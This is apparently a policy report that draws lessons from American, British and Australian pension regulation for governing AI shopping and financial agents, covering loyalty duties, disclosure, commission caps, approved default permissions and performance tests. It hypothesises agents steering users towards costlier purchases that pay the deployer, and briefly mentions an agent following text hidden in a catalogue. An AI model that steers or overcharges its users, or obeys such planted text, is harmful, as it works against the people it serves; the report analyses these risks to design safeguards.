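| Ensure that the agent doesn't steer users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests | Ban on self-dealing | ERISA's ban doesn't depend on how much the plan lost |
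| Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user consents to something else | No close equivalent | A company could break this rule without causing any harm |
| Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions | No close equivalent | A default fund invests people's money without asking them |

The second obligation is weakened by covering only material harm. A court might not consider the $25 overpayment in Riedl and Desai's shopping example material, and it would be less likely to consider a $5 overpayment material. Yet deployers are most tempted to steer users when the losses are small. An outright ban like ERISA's on taking payments from a plan's suppliers would avoid disputes over what is material, but it would also outlaw harmless referral fees.

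The duty also needs to cover how a company designs its agent. Suppose a deployer lets the agent search only shops that pay the deployer. If a court treated the choice of shops as product design, as American courts treat the matching formula in a pension plan, the user would have no claim. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require the deployer to disclose its deals with the shops, but limiting the duty to the delegated task could let the deployer argue that the choice of shops is product design and falls outside the duty.

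A duty of loyalty doesn't clearly cover a model's own tendencies, such as recommending more expensive flights to richer users. The proposal bans only steering users towards the company's own products and partners. A duty of care would fit this problem better, because it would require the company to test the agent properly.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would set up a register of trusted agent providers at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Providers would have to meet basic privacy and security standards. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the draft also prohibits behaviour that "benefit[s] the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This wording covers a biased purchase that earns the provider a commission, but it may not cover a biased recommendation that earns nobody anything.

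Under the draft, the government's standards institute would also have to develop agent credentials that expire and that users can revoke. Agents now usually log in with their users' details, so a bank can't tell the two apart or see what the user has authorised. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't require companies to adopt the new credentials, and suggest making adoption a condition of joining the register.

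### What British regulators expect

British regulators are applying existing law to AI agents. In guidance published in March 2026, the CMA told businesses that consumer law covers an AI agent in the same way as a human employee. *When AI Acts* (Chan, 2026) notes that a business is responsible even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

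That guidance is mainly for businesses whose agents deal with customers, answering questions or handling refunds. A personal agent, which works for the customer, raises a different problem, because the company that supplies it may gain from a purchase that is bad for the customer. In October, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement from the CMA, the FCA and the regulators for data protection and communications, set out how existing law applies to personal agents.

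The first big test came on 24 November, when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. The CMA (2026) said suppliers must act in good faith, make an agent's risks clear and let people control how much it does alone. It also said suppliers' terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. After several weeks of talks with the CMA, Meta made its terms fairer, though the CMA didn't say what changed.

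This shows that a regulator can get results before anyone is harmed, provided the company talks to it, but not all companies do. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes a letter in which the same four regulators told ministers that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

A duty to deal fairly is also weaker than a duty of loyalty. Consumer law would stop a company from claiming that its agent searches the whole market when it searches only shops that pay the company, but it doesn't generally require the company to find the user the best offer. The FCA's Consumer Duty goes further by requiring firms to avoid foreseeable harm and support customers' financial goals, but it isn't a fiduciary duty and applies only to firms the FCA regulates.

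Much therefore depends on which companies need the FCA's authorisation. The Mills Review, published in July, found the present boundary broadly sound because it depends on what a firm does, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The difficulty is with general-purpose AI tools, which influence people's financial decisions but fall outside the boundary. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* says the review told the FCA to examine these tools within three to six months. The review also advised the FCA to seek new direct powers in the longer term, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*.

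The FCA set out its expectations for agentic AI in November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. It has to look at what its agent does, because giving financial advice, arranging loans or making payments may require authorisation. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that a product can come to need authorisation later, for example if an app that only showed information starts to act on it.

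This is close to ERISA's approach of looking at what people do. It shares the weakness that companies can design their products to stay just outside the definition.

### Which company owes the duty

Suppose an agent buys its user a poor insurance policy. The deployer may have told it to prefer certain insurers, the model may have learned to choose whatever comes first on a page, or a supplier of search tools may have left out the best policy. Under a rule like ERISA's, each company would be responsible for the part it controlled, but the user can't tell which part went wrong.

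A company can greatly influence a pension plan without owing it a fiduciary duty. In Hecker v. Deere (2009), a federal appeals court held that Fidelity wasn't a fiduciary when it helped shape the fund menu of Deere, a machinery maker, because Deere had the final say. Yet Pool and colleagues found that administrators protected their own poorly performing funds from removal, even though employers formally controlled the menus. An AI developer could similarly say that the deployer makes the decisions, and the deployer could say that the user does, because the user approved them.

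Under ERISA, a fiduciary is also liable for another fiduciary's breach if it knowingly takes part, makes the breach possible by neglecting its own duties, or knows about it and does nothing. A deployer that learned of a bias in the model and kept using it could therefore be liable along with the developer. This rule would apply only if the law made both of them fiduciaries, as Genasci Smith and colleagues propose.

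The British rule is simpler for users. Albu reports that an authorised firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. A user can complain to one company, which can try to recover any compensation it pays from its suppliers. But the firm may be unable to correct a fault in the model, because better instructions don't always change what a model does. Only the developer can retrain the model, so it makes sense to hold the firm responsible to the user and also give the developer a duty to test for such faults and fix them.

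### Proving a breach that nobody saw

Pension savers at least know which fund they are in, and American plans must report their finances to the government every year. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users cannot see when an AI agent is steering them, because they never see the offers it rejected.

Once someone investigates, an AI agent can be easier to judge than a pension fund. The workers in the Intel case have struggled to find a fair comparison, but an investigator could run the same agent with and without an instruction to favour a sponsor. If it bought the sponsor's product in 240 of 400 trials with the instruction and 80 of 400 without it, the difference of 40 percentage points would be far too large to attribute to chance.

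The investigator would need the company's instructions, the same version of the model and the offers that were available at the time. The company holds most of this and may have retired the model. An American court normally won't order a company to hand over its records until the user has made a plausible case, which is hard to do without those records. A duty of loyalty would therefore need a duty to keep records.

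If a deployer took a commission on a purchase, the rule from Cunningham could help by requiring the deployer to prove that the purchase served the user. The user would need to show only that the commission existed, which would be disclosed under the first of Stanford's four obligations. The deployer could defend itself by showing that the product was the cheapest suitable one. Honest companies would have to keep better records, and some weak claims would get further in court than they should.

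The duty of loyalty wouldn't help with a bias that earns the company no commission. A claim would then depend on how carefully the company tested its agent. Once independent researchers have published evidence of a bias in popular models, a company that never checks for it will find it hard to show it took care. The continuing duty to monitor investments, from Tibble, also suits AI agents, because a test of last year's model reveals little about this year's.

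### Whether small losses lead to lawsuits

Lawyers take on pension cases because ERISA lets one worker sue on behalf of the whole plan. Suppose a plan overcharges each of its 20,000 members by $60 a year for six years. Each member loses $360, too little to pay for a lawyer. Together they lose $7.2 million, and a lawyer who receives a third of that earns $2.4 million.

An AI agent with a million users could do far more damage in total. If each user lost $60 a year, together they would lose $60 million. But a court would find it harder to hear their claims together than those of pension plan members, because the users would have bought different things on different days, while plan members often hold the same few funds. Many American companies' terms also require customers to settle disputes one at a time, outside court. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that lawsuits by users wouldn't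 be enough, and want companies to report serious failures to the FTC.

Compensation alone wouldn't deter a company that rarely gets caught. If it earns $10 million from steering its users and has a one in twenty chance of having to repay it, its expected cost is $500,000. At those odds, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make steering unprofitable. The CMA's maximum fine for a large company would exceed that, and for one with the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026, it would be about $3.5 billion.

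Fines don't automatically repay users, but in Britain, customers of authorised financial firms can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and it can order the firm to compensate them. A user who noticed they had lost £25 could use the service if the loss happened through an authorised firm's agent, but probably not if it happened through a general-purpose chatbot.

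## Disclosure, charge caps and approved designs

A lawsuit can repay savers only after they have lost money. Governments have also tried to prevent losses by making companies disclose their fees, capping those fees, and telling employers which kinds of default fund they can safely use. Disclosure helps only savers who read the notice and act on it. A fee cap also protects savers who ignore the notice, and a list of approved fund types can protect them from unsuitable investments.

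### The American fee rules of 2012

Until 2012, American savers mostly had to look in each fund's prospectus to find out what their pension funds cost. Many employers knew little more, and some did not know that funds they offered were paying the plan's administrator.

The Labor Department then introduced two rules. The first requires firms that serve a pension plan to tell the employer how much they expect to earn from it, including any payments from funds, and the employer must consider whether the total is reasonable. The second requires the employer to send savers a comparison of the plan's funds, showing each fund's yearly cost, past returns and a benchmark.

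Kronlund, Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2021), in *Out of Sight No More?*, found that savers paid more attention to fees after the reform when they divided their money among funds. The response was stronger in plans with large average contributions and weaker in plans with many funds. Savers also paid more attention to short-term returns, which are a poor guide to future returns. The study gives little reason to expect much response from default savers, since a comparison of funds helps only people willing to choose between them.

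The rules probably had more effect through employers. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Badoer, Costello and James (2018) followed 39,519 plans from 2010 to 2014. Indirect payments to service firms, which mostly come from funds, fell by 36% relative to their average. In the largest quarter of plans, higher direct charges offset this, so total payments didn't change. In the smaller half, total payments fell by about a tenth, or 0.043% of assets. A saver with $50,000 in one of these smaller plans would be about $21 a year better off.

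Hidden payments let administrators charge naive employers more than wary ones for the same service. Suppose a wary employer agrees to pay $12,000 and refuses to let the administrator take money from funds. A naive employer accepts a bill for $5,000, while the administrator collects another $10,000 from the funds. The naive employer thinks it has the better deal, but its workers are paying $15,000. Once the administrator has to reveal the $10,000, the two offers are easy to compare. Large employers often had specialists who already knew to ask about such payments, which would explain why the total fell only at smaller plans.

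Fund companies also introduced almost three times as many new share classes for retirement plans in 2012 as in 2011, mainly because they added share classes with lower built-in distribution fees, a common source of payments to administrators. New share classes for ordinary investors showed no such increase. Neuberger Berman's Genesis fund had passed 0.40% a year to the administrator of Protective Life's plan. In March 2013, the company introduced share classes without these distribution fees for seven funds.

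The estimate of total payments is less certain than the change in how funds charged. About 40% of plans reported some indirect payments only as a formula, so Badoer and colleagues couldn't count them in dollars. But they found that investors moved out of retirement share classes with high distribution fees, relative to similar classes for ordinary investors, so a general change in taste is an unlikely explanation.

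### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

Employers have a legal duty to consider what administrators disclose, but people advised by someone with a conflict of interest have no such duty and may not know how much to discount the advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the number of participants as 147 students. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for an accurate guess. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

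Advisers in one group earned more when the estimator was accurate, while those in the other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed high. In one of these two groups, a note in large type under the advice explained how the adviser was paid.

| How advisers earned money | Average suggestion (average true value: $18.16) |
|---|---|
| From accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 |
| From high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 |
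| From high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 |

Conflicted advisers suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates without the note, and more than $7 above them with it. Estimators discounted the advice, but not enough, so they earned less than they would have without the note, and the advisers earned more. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) describes a second set of experiments, using house prices in Pittsburgh, that had much the same result.

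Some advisers exaggerated because they expected the estimator to discount what they said. Disclosure can also ease an adviser's conscience. In a follow-up experiment, people judged it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a warning.

The warning can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers gained only if the person chose the other. When these advisers recommended the worse die without disclosing their interest, 52% of people followed the advice, compared with 81% when they disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they found it more awkward to refuse because refusing seemed like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

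They were less likely to follow the bad advice if someone else gave the warning privately, if they could decide alone, or if they had time to think. A second, unbiased opinion also helped, but only when both opinions arrived together with honest labels and the biased one was obviously biased.

Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure works. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that these studies tend to make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. That may be true, but the experiments in which students guess at coins for an afternoon are not very realistic either, because a pension administrator has a reputation to protect and an employer can hire a consultant. The coin experiments are a good reason to doubt that a warning is enough by itself, but they don't contradict the fall in fees at smaller American plans,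 where disclosure reached a buyer who could negotiate.

### Can users see what an agent rejected?

The user of an AI agent is in a worse position than a small employer, because the user normally sees only what the agent bought or recommended. An employer can look at the other funds on the market, and a saver can look at the other funds on the menu. A notice that the deployer "may receive commissions" does not show the user any alternatives to compare.

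A useful disclosure would list the offers the agent considered, with their prices and any payment to the deployer. But an agent that searches only the three most expensive of five shops, as in the kettle example, could truthfully show that it had picked the cheapest offer on its list. So the deployer would also have to say which shops the agent could search.

Few people would read such a list for every purchase, so deployers should publish it in a standard format that a computer can read and that another company's agent, a consumer group or a regulator can check. A checker with thousands of lists could find a pattern that no single user would notice. The checker would need users' permission, because the lists would reveal a lot about their lives. This arrangement comes closest to the American rule for employers, which worked because the reader had the means and a reason to compare.

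Stanford's proposed duty of loyalty would require deployers to tell users about commercial ties, but the coin experiment suggests this could backfire. An AI model has no conscience to ease, though it has learned from text by people who have one. A developer could test whether disclosure makes a model's advice more biased by giving it the same instructions, containing a conflict of interest, with and without a disclosure notice and comparing its recommendations. The deployer's staff are a more obvious concern, because they may feel freer to write biased instructions once users are shown a warning.

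People may not mind offending software, and would then feel less pressure to follow an agent's bad advice after it discloses a commission. If the pressure is just as strong, the payment app could disclose the commission instead of the agent. That would resemble the private warning from someone else, which worked better in the dice experiment.

### How Britain came to cap charges

In 2013 the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition regulator, studied the £275 billion market for defined contribution workplace pensions. About five million people were saving in it, and automatic enrolment would soon add up to nine million more. According to its *OFT agrees reforms to UK defined contribution pensions market*, employers often lacked the ability or the incentive to judge whether a pension was good value. Morningstar reported the regulator's conclusion that "competition alone cannot be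 relied upon" to get savers a good deal.

It was most worried about £30 billion in old plans with high charges and £10 billion in small trust-based plans. Yearly management charges were 26% higher on average in plans from before 2001 than in newer ones, and the older plans were more likely to have additional charges. The insurers that provided many of these older plans agreed to an audit.

The regulator wanted clearer information for employers and asked the government to consider banning both built-in adviser commissions and higher charges for people who stopped contributing, but it didn't ask for a cap. The government introduced one in April 2015, limiting yearly charges to 0.75% of savings in default funds that employers use for automatic enrolment. The government argued in its impact assessment that earlier attempts to solve the problem without legislation had achieved little, and the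 pensions minister, Steve Webb, promised to "put charges in a vice", according to Morningstar.

The cap covers administration and investment charges. People's Pension's *What is the charge cap?* explains that the cap excludes transaction costs, which a fund pays when it buys and sells investments. A saver with £20,000 therefore pays at most £150 a year, plus transaction costs.

### What happened to charges

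The cap mostly helped workers at small firms. *Pension Charges Survey 2016* (Wood, Young and colleagues) covered 15.1 million pension accounts. In contract-based plans with 12 or fewer members, the average charge had fallen by 0.2 percentage points in a year. Large employers had usually already negotiated charges below the 0.75% cap.

Plans that employers couldn't use for automatic enrolment were exempt from the cap, which makes them a useful comparison. By 2016 their charges had hardly changed, except that very few members still paid more than 1%. In the exempt contract-based plans, only 21% of members paid 0.75% or less, compared with 98% in the capped ones. The exempt plans tended to be older, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests the cap brought down the highest charges.

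The charge cap probably had little effect on the average charge. The ABI, the British insurers' trade body, pointed out in 2013 that new automatic-enrolment plans already charged only 0.51%. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Pension charges survey 2020* (2021) found that the average in capped plans was 0.48% by 2020. Among comparable providers, the average in capped plans had risen by 0.01 percentage points since 2016, while the average in exempt plans had fallen by 0.20 points, to 0.53%. Something other than the cap was lowering charges in the exempt plans, perhaps pressure from the new governance committees or a wish to close old products.

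A percentage cap works badly on small accounts if providers may also charge a flat fee. The British rules allow a flat fee of up to £25 a year alongside a lower percentage. Someone who changed jobs and left £300 behind could pay £20 plus 0.5%, which is over 7% of the account each year. In 2022 the government banned flat fees on accounts of £100 or less. Australia capped most fees at 3% a year on accounts below A$6,000.

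A regulator also has to measure the costs outside the cap to know whether the cap is working. Keeping transaction costs outside it makes some sense, because a fund may need to trade to protect its members. But in 2016 only four of the 14 providers in the survey could estimate their funds' continuing transaction costs, and some trustees admitted they didn't know what transaction costs were. By 2020 enough providers could report them to give an average of 0.069% a year.

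### Do caps push funds towards cheap assets?

Before the cap took effect, critics warned that it would limit what default funds could hold. theHRDIRECTOR's *New changes to pension charges and governance* predicted that all but the largest plans would have to use index funds.

By 2020 about two thirds of providers had no direct investments in illiquid assets, such as property or private companies, in their default funds. But the average charge was 0.27 percentage points below the cap, so most providers could have afforded some. Providers told the government that savers need to be able to move their money every day and that higher costs make a fund look uncompetitive to employers who choose on price, and both obstacles would exist without a cap.

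The complaint is more convincing about performance fees, which a manager earns only if an investment does well. Suppose a default fund charges 0.48% and puts 5% of its money into a private fund that charges an extra 2% a year plus a fifth of any gain. In a year without gains, the total charge is 0.58%. If the private fund gains 25%, its performance fee adds 0.25 points and takes the total to 0.83%, so the provider breaks the cap because the investment did well for savers.

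Since April 2023, trustees have been able to exclude certain performance fees when calculating charges under the cap. In November 2026, the FCA proposed a similar exemption for the workplace defaults it regulates, with comments due by 14 January 2027 (Financial News, *FCA proposes exempting performance fees from 0.75% pension charge cap*, 2026). The proposal fits a wider British move from judging pensions on cost to judging them on value.

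An exemption removes an obstacle, but it also weakens the protection. If the private fund in the example loses 20% the following year, its investments are back where they started, but the saver has still paid the performance fee unless the manager has to return it. A provider can also move more of its charges into whichever category is exempt.

### What a cap would limit when the agent is free

Many AI agents are free or charge a fixed subscription. A cap on that price would do little about an agent that costs the user money by buying the wrong thing. A regulator could try to limit overpayment by comparing each purchase with the best price available. This might work for kettles but would be very hard for insurance.

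A regulator could more easily cap the commission. In Riedl and Desai's shopping example, a 5% commission would tempt a deployer to steer the user to a $450 item over a $425 one if it gave the user's interests a weight below 0.47. A 1% cap would reduce the commission to $4.50 and the threshold to 0.15. But if the cheaper item cost $448, the threshold would be 0.69 even with the cap. So a cap would prevent the worst steering but still allow steering that causes small losses.

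In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the size of the commission made little consistent difference to how most models behaved, so a cap would probably have to work by changing the company's incentives.

Britain's ban on commissions in workplace pensions is a closer precedent than its cap on charges. Advisers used to collect commission from the savings of workers they had never met. In 2015, four providers in the survey still paid continuing commission on contract-based plans for automatic enrolment, affecting as many as 10% to 20% of the employers using such plans. A year later, only one still paid it on plans the ban covered. That provider couldn't get out of its contracts with advisers and had to pay the commission with its own money. Wood and colleagues found that the banned charges had also become extremely rare in plans the ban didn't cover.

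The ban depended on commissions being easy to identify and on somebody else being willing to pay for the advice, and AI agents only partly meet these conditions. A fee on each completed sale is easy to identify, but a deployer could replace it with a yearly payment for access, an advertising contract or a share in the seller. When British advisers lost commission on new sales, they similarly turned to "consultancy charges", which the government then banned as well.

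Employers could also pay for pension advice themselves, whereas someone who uses a free agent may be unable or unwilling to pay for one. A complete ban on payments from sellers might therefore leave poorer users without an agent. A deployer could keep offering a free agent by charging every seller the same fixed amount per order. It would then earn no more from one seller than another, or from an expensive item than a cheap one, though it would still earn money whenever the user bought something.

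### America's list of approved defaults

Fear of lawsuits had led many American employers to choose cash-like defaults. To carry out the 2006 pension law, the Labor Department published a list of "qualified default investment alternatives" in October 2007.

The employer can choose from three approved long-term designs: a target-date fund, a balanced fund that suits the workforce as a whole, or a service that manages each worker's account individually. All three must be diversified. A cash-like fund qualifies only for the first 120 days, which gives new workers time to opt out. The department refused to approve such a fund as a long-term default for new contributions, although many people defended funds that aim for a stable value.

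An employer that follows the rules isn't liable for losses merely because it invested a worker's money without instructions. It has to give workers notice in advance and every year, and let them move their money at least once a quarter. It must also choose the fund carefully and keep monitoring it.

Cash-like funds were the usual default in 2001, but nearly all of Vanguard's plans with automatic enrolment now use a target-date fund. The 2007 list of approved designs contributed to this shift by removing employers' main reason to stay with cash, though target-date funds were already becoming popular before then.

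Funds with very different levels of risk could qualify for the list, because the rules require a mix of investments that becomes more cautious as the saver ages but don't specify how cautious. During the financial crisis in 2008, target-date funds for people retiring in 2010 lost nearly 25% on average, and the worst lost 41%.

The rules don't set a maximum fee or a minimum return, and they allow a provider to fill the fund with its own products. An employer could still be liable for choosing such a fund carelessly, but in practice a worker has to find the problem and sue. An employer that knows target-date funds are "qualified" may also spend less time checking whether a particular one is any good.

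### Australia's standard product

Since January 2014, Australian employers have had to pay contributions into a MySuper product for workers who don't choose a fund. A trustee can offer a MySuper product only with the regulator's authorisation.

The rules make these products simple and comparable. Each has a single diversified investment strategy, which can change with the member's age. The trustee may charge only certain kinds of fee and can't pay commissions out of members' savings. It generally has to charge all members on the same basis, although large employers can negotiate lower administration fees. A standard one-page "dashboard" shows fees, returns and risk. Trustees must consider each year whether their product is large enough to serve its members well.

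Unlike the American list, this design removed commissions directly and didn't rely on each employer to check. But it standardised the kinds of fee without limiting their overall level, and authorisation didn't guarantee good investments. Some MySuper products did badly for years, which is why Australia later added a performance test.

Older accounts were a weak point because some trustees delayed moving them into MySuper. A standard for AI agents would have the same problem if it covered only new users. An agent set up two years ago, with broad permissions its user has since forgotten, probably needs the new settings most.

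### An approved default setting for AI agents

People who start using an agent often accept whatever permissions it comes with, and a deployer that earns money from purchases has a reason to make those permissions broad. An approved setting would give new users safer permissions and still let them choose others. It could have four parts.

| Default setting | Nearest rule or standard | What could still go wrong |
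|---|---|---|
| A limit on each purchase and on monthly spending | The 2025 agent payment standards from Google and from OpenAI and Stripe | The agent overpays within the limit |
| Confirmation before anything the user can't undo | ChatGPT Wallet's security check on every purchase | The user approves without reading |
| No payments from sellers to the deployer | Bans on commission in British and Australian defaults, which don't cover agents | The model has a bias that nobody pays for |
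| Permissions that expire unless the user renews them | Expiring credentials in Senator Warner's draft bill | The user renews them out of habit |

Spending limits are the easiest part, because a payment company can enforce them whatever the model does. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, lets a user approve an exact basket or, if they will be away, sign conditions such as a maximum price in advance. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the same month, uses payment tokens that work with only one seller and only up to a set amount. An agent that misreads its instructions, or follows text hidden in a catalogue, still can't spend more than the token allows.

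But a spending limit doesn't ensure that an agent acts in its user's interest. With a limit of £500 a month, an agent that regularly overpays by 3% can cost its user about £175 a year without reaching the limit.

Confirmation works best if agents seldom ask for it, because people who get thirty requests a week will start to approve them without reading. The law gives a rough guide to which purchases an agent could make without asking. British shoppers can cancel most online orders within 14 days, but usually not a flight or a hotel booking for a particular date, so an agent could buy a kettle without confirmation but ask before booking a flight. For large commitments, such as moving a pension, the setting could add a day's delay, since people in the dice experiment were less likely to follow bad advice when they had time to think.

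None of these standards bans referral fees. When OpenAI and Stripe published their protocol, OpenAI was also introducing its own fee for merchants. British regulators come closer to a general rule on permissions than on payments. When Meta launched Muse, the CMA demanded that people be able to control how much an agent does alone, but it didn't prescribe the settings an agent should start with.

If a government approved a default setting, companies would want legal protection for using it, as American employers have. Some protection would be reasonable. A company that set an approved £500 limit shouldn't have to defend itself in court against the claim that £400 would have been wiser. But the protection shouldn't cover how the agent chooses. Otherwise a company could steer its users towards expensive insurance, get them to confirm the purchase, and defend itself by pointing to the approved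 limit.

American employers must still monitor the default fund when they use the approved list. An AI agent's user has no employer to monitor the agent, so the Australian approach of authorising each product fits better. The regulator could verify a spending limit once by checking the payment system, but it would need to test the agent's choices again each time the developer replaced the model.

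## Performance tests and their side effects

In August 2021 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's pension funds, tested 76 MySuper products and failed 13, which held about a million accounts. All 13 products had met MySuper's design rules, so an approved design evidently wasn't enough to protect people from years of poor returns.

APRA has repeated the test every year since. It judges trustees on what they delivered, and it doesn't depend on savers noticing anything.

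### How the Australian test works

Each trustee tells APRA what mix of investments its product aims to hold. APRA then works out what that mix would have earned over the past ten years if the trustee had simply bought market indices. This is the product's benchmark. Treasury's *Annual Superannuation Performance Test* (2024) sets out the formula:

score = (actual return − benchmark return) + (median fee − actual fee)

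The returns are yearly averages after investment costs. The fees are only the latest year's administration fees on an A$50,000 account, and APRA compares them with the median for similar products. A product fails if its score is below −0.50 percentage points.

If a fund aims to hold 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and the share index returned 8% a year and the bond index 3%, its benchmark is 6%. The fund earned 5.55%, so it is 0.45 points behind. It also charges 0.35% for administration when the median is 0.23%, which lowers its score by another 0.12 points. Its score is −0.57 and it fails. If the trustee cuts the fee to 0.25% before the test, the score rises to −0.47 and the fund passes, even though members paid the higher fee for the previous nine years. The government wanted weak funds to face this pressure to cut fees.

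A trustee whose product fails the test must tell its members in writing. If the product fails two years in a row, the trustee can't accept new members into it until it passes again. APRA's *The 2026 annual superannuation performance test* (2026) adds that a trustee must find out what went wrong and fix it, or plan to move members elsewhere if that would serve them best.

### Few members left, but most of the funds did

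In 2023 the government extended the test to many products that savers pick for themselves. The table shows failures among both kinds.

| Year | MySuper products that failed | Other products that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13 | Not tested |
| 2022 | 5 | Not tested |
| 2023 | 1 | 96 |
| 2024 | 0 | 37 |
| 2025 | 0 | 7 |
| 2026 | 1 | 11 |

Only one default product failed the performance test in 2026, and it belongs to a fund for building workers in Queensland. The other 11 products that failed were on platforms, which let people assemble their own portfolios, usually with a financial adviser's help.

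The letters prompted surprisingly few members to leave. By November 2021, APRA (2021) had counted fewer than 68,000 closed accounts in the 13 failed products, 7% of the total. Those accounts held 4.2% of the money, or about A$32,000 each, compared with an average of roughly A$52,000 across the failed products, so members with larger balances don't seem to have been quicker to leave. Treasury reports a fall of around 10% in the number of accounts in the five months after each test and takes it as a sign that members became more engaged, but some of those who left would have closed their accounts anyway, for instance after changing jobs.

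Trustees reacted much more strongly. By early 2024, 14 default products had failed at least once. Thirteen of them had closed or were about to, and the other had improved. Mergers had moved more than 800,000 accounts to better-performing funds. Coates and Moloney, of the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, count 88 MySuper products in October 2020 and 69 in June 2022. Small Australian funds were already merging before the test, so not every closure can be attributed to it, but a fund that may soon lose the right to accept new members has an obvious reason to merge or close sooner.

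Fees also fell. Moloney puts the cut at 20% for members of the funds that failed the test in 2021, a saving of more than A$100 million. APRA (2022) found that 5.1 million MySuper members were paying less than they had a year earlier.

The difference between good and bad default funds has also narrowed. According to APRA's *2026 Comprehensive Product Performance Package*, someone who started with A$50,000 in a weaker product in 2014 had about A$11,300 less after seven years than someone in a stronger one. For the seven years to 2026, the difference was about A$7,400. Different market conditions in the two periods could account for some of the change.

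Performance tests are probably the most effective remedy in the history of default pensions. They worked because the regulator already had every fund's returns and a failing fund could move its members to another fund.

### How a poor mix can pass

The benchmark is based on the asset mix the trustee chose, so the test measures how well the trustee carried out its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

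Two hypothetical funds for young workers both charge the median fee over a decade in which shares again return 8% a year and bonds 3%.

The first fund holds only 40% in shares, far too little for most 30-year-olds. It earns 4.9% against a benchmark of 5%, so it scores −0.1 and passes easily. The second holds 80% in shares, so its benchmark is 7%. It earns 6.4%, scores −0.6 and fails. A member who began with A$50,000 and added nothing would have about A$80,700 in the fund that passed and A$93,000 in the one that failed. But the second fund's members get a letter suggesting they consider moving, and any who moved to the first would probably regret it.

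The second fund deserved some criticism, because the member would have had about A$98,400 with the same mix in plain index funds. It also took more risk than the first fund and might have ended up behind it in a bad decade for shares. But a test that passes the first fund and fails the second gives trustees no reason to rethink a poor mix.

The Productivity Commission, the government advisory body that proposed the test, knew about this gap. It expected other rules to cover it, such as trustees' duty to show regulators that their investments suit their members.

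APRA's *Comprehensive Product Performance Package 2026* (2026) suggests the gap matters. APRA also compares each product with a simple, cheap portfolio of similar risk. Of the products outside MySuper whose trustees set the mix, 95% did worse against the simple portfolio than against their own benchmark. A broader measure combines both comparisons with a ranking against similar products. On that measure, 8.7% of MySuper products were at least half a point behind, while only 2% failed the official test. Listed shares did very well over the decade, which raised the returns of simple portfolios that held a lot of them, so the 95% may overstate how badly trustees chose.

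### Why a sensible trustee would stay near the benchmark

Tracking error measures how far a fund's return strays from its benchmark in a typical year. It is the standard deviation of the yearly difference between the two. A fund that owns almost exactly what is in the benchmark index might have a tracking error of 0.5 percentage points, and one that chooses its own investments might have a tracking error of 2 percentage points.

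Over ten years, good and bad luck partly cancel out. If the years are independent, the standard deviation of the ten-year average is the yearly tracking error divided by √10. If returns are also normally distributed and the fund charges a median fee, the chance of scoring below −0.50 can be calculated from that standard deviation.

| Yearly tracking error | Expected lead over the benchmark | Chance of failing one test |
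|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0 | Under 0.1% |
| 1 point | 0 | 6% |
| 2 points | 0 | 21% |
| 2 points | 0.3 points a year | 10% |

The manager in the last row earns an extra 0.3 points a year, a worthwhile gain that few managers achieve. Yet this fund has a one in ten chance of failing the test, compared with less than one in a thousand for an unskilled fund that copies the index. A trustee who could lose the whole business by failing might well choose to copy the index.

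The Conexus Institute (2023), which studies Australian pensions, also concluded that because the consequences of failing are so severe, it is "rational" for trustees to make sure they are extremely likely to pass. A wide margin doesn't protect a fund for long, because each test drops the oldest year and adds a new one. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the test is a very strong incentive for one task.

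### Do funds really hug the benchmark?

Australians call this behaviour benchmark hugging. The industry was already warning about it the day after the first results, when Dastoor (2021), in *YFYS test will lead to 'herd mentality'*, quoted the investment chief of HESTA, a large fund, as saying that every fund was now thinking about its tracking error.

The most specific evidence comes from Chant West, a pension research firm. InvestorDaily's *Super performance test is driving investment decisions* reports that the firm knew of several funds that dropped strategies in 2021 for straying too far from the test's benchmark. Some of these strategies protect a portfolio when markets fall. Shares and bonds both fell sharply in the following financial year, and Chant West thinks the strategies would have helped members a great deal.

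ASFA's *Strengthening the Superannuation Performance Test* (2026), a submission from the funds' main industry body, says funds generally agree that the test somewhat affects what they hold. Each fund can take on only limited tracking error, and funds close to failing can take on the least. The test most discourages investment in hospitals, affordable housing and power lines, because they tend to have lower risk and lower returns than the infrastructure indices used to assess them. But ASFA also says that the test alone isn't preventing a large amount of investment, and that disclosure rules and uncertainty about energy policy are obstacles too.

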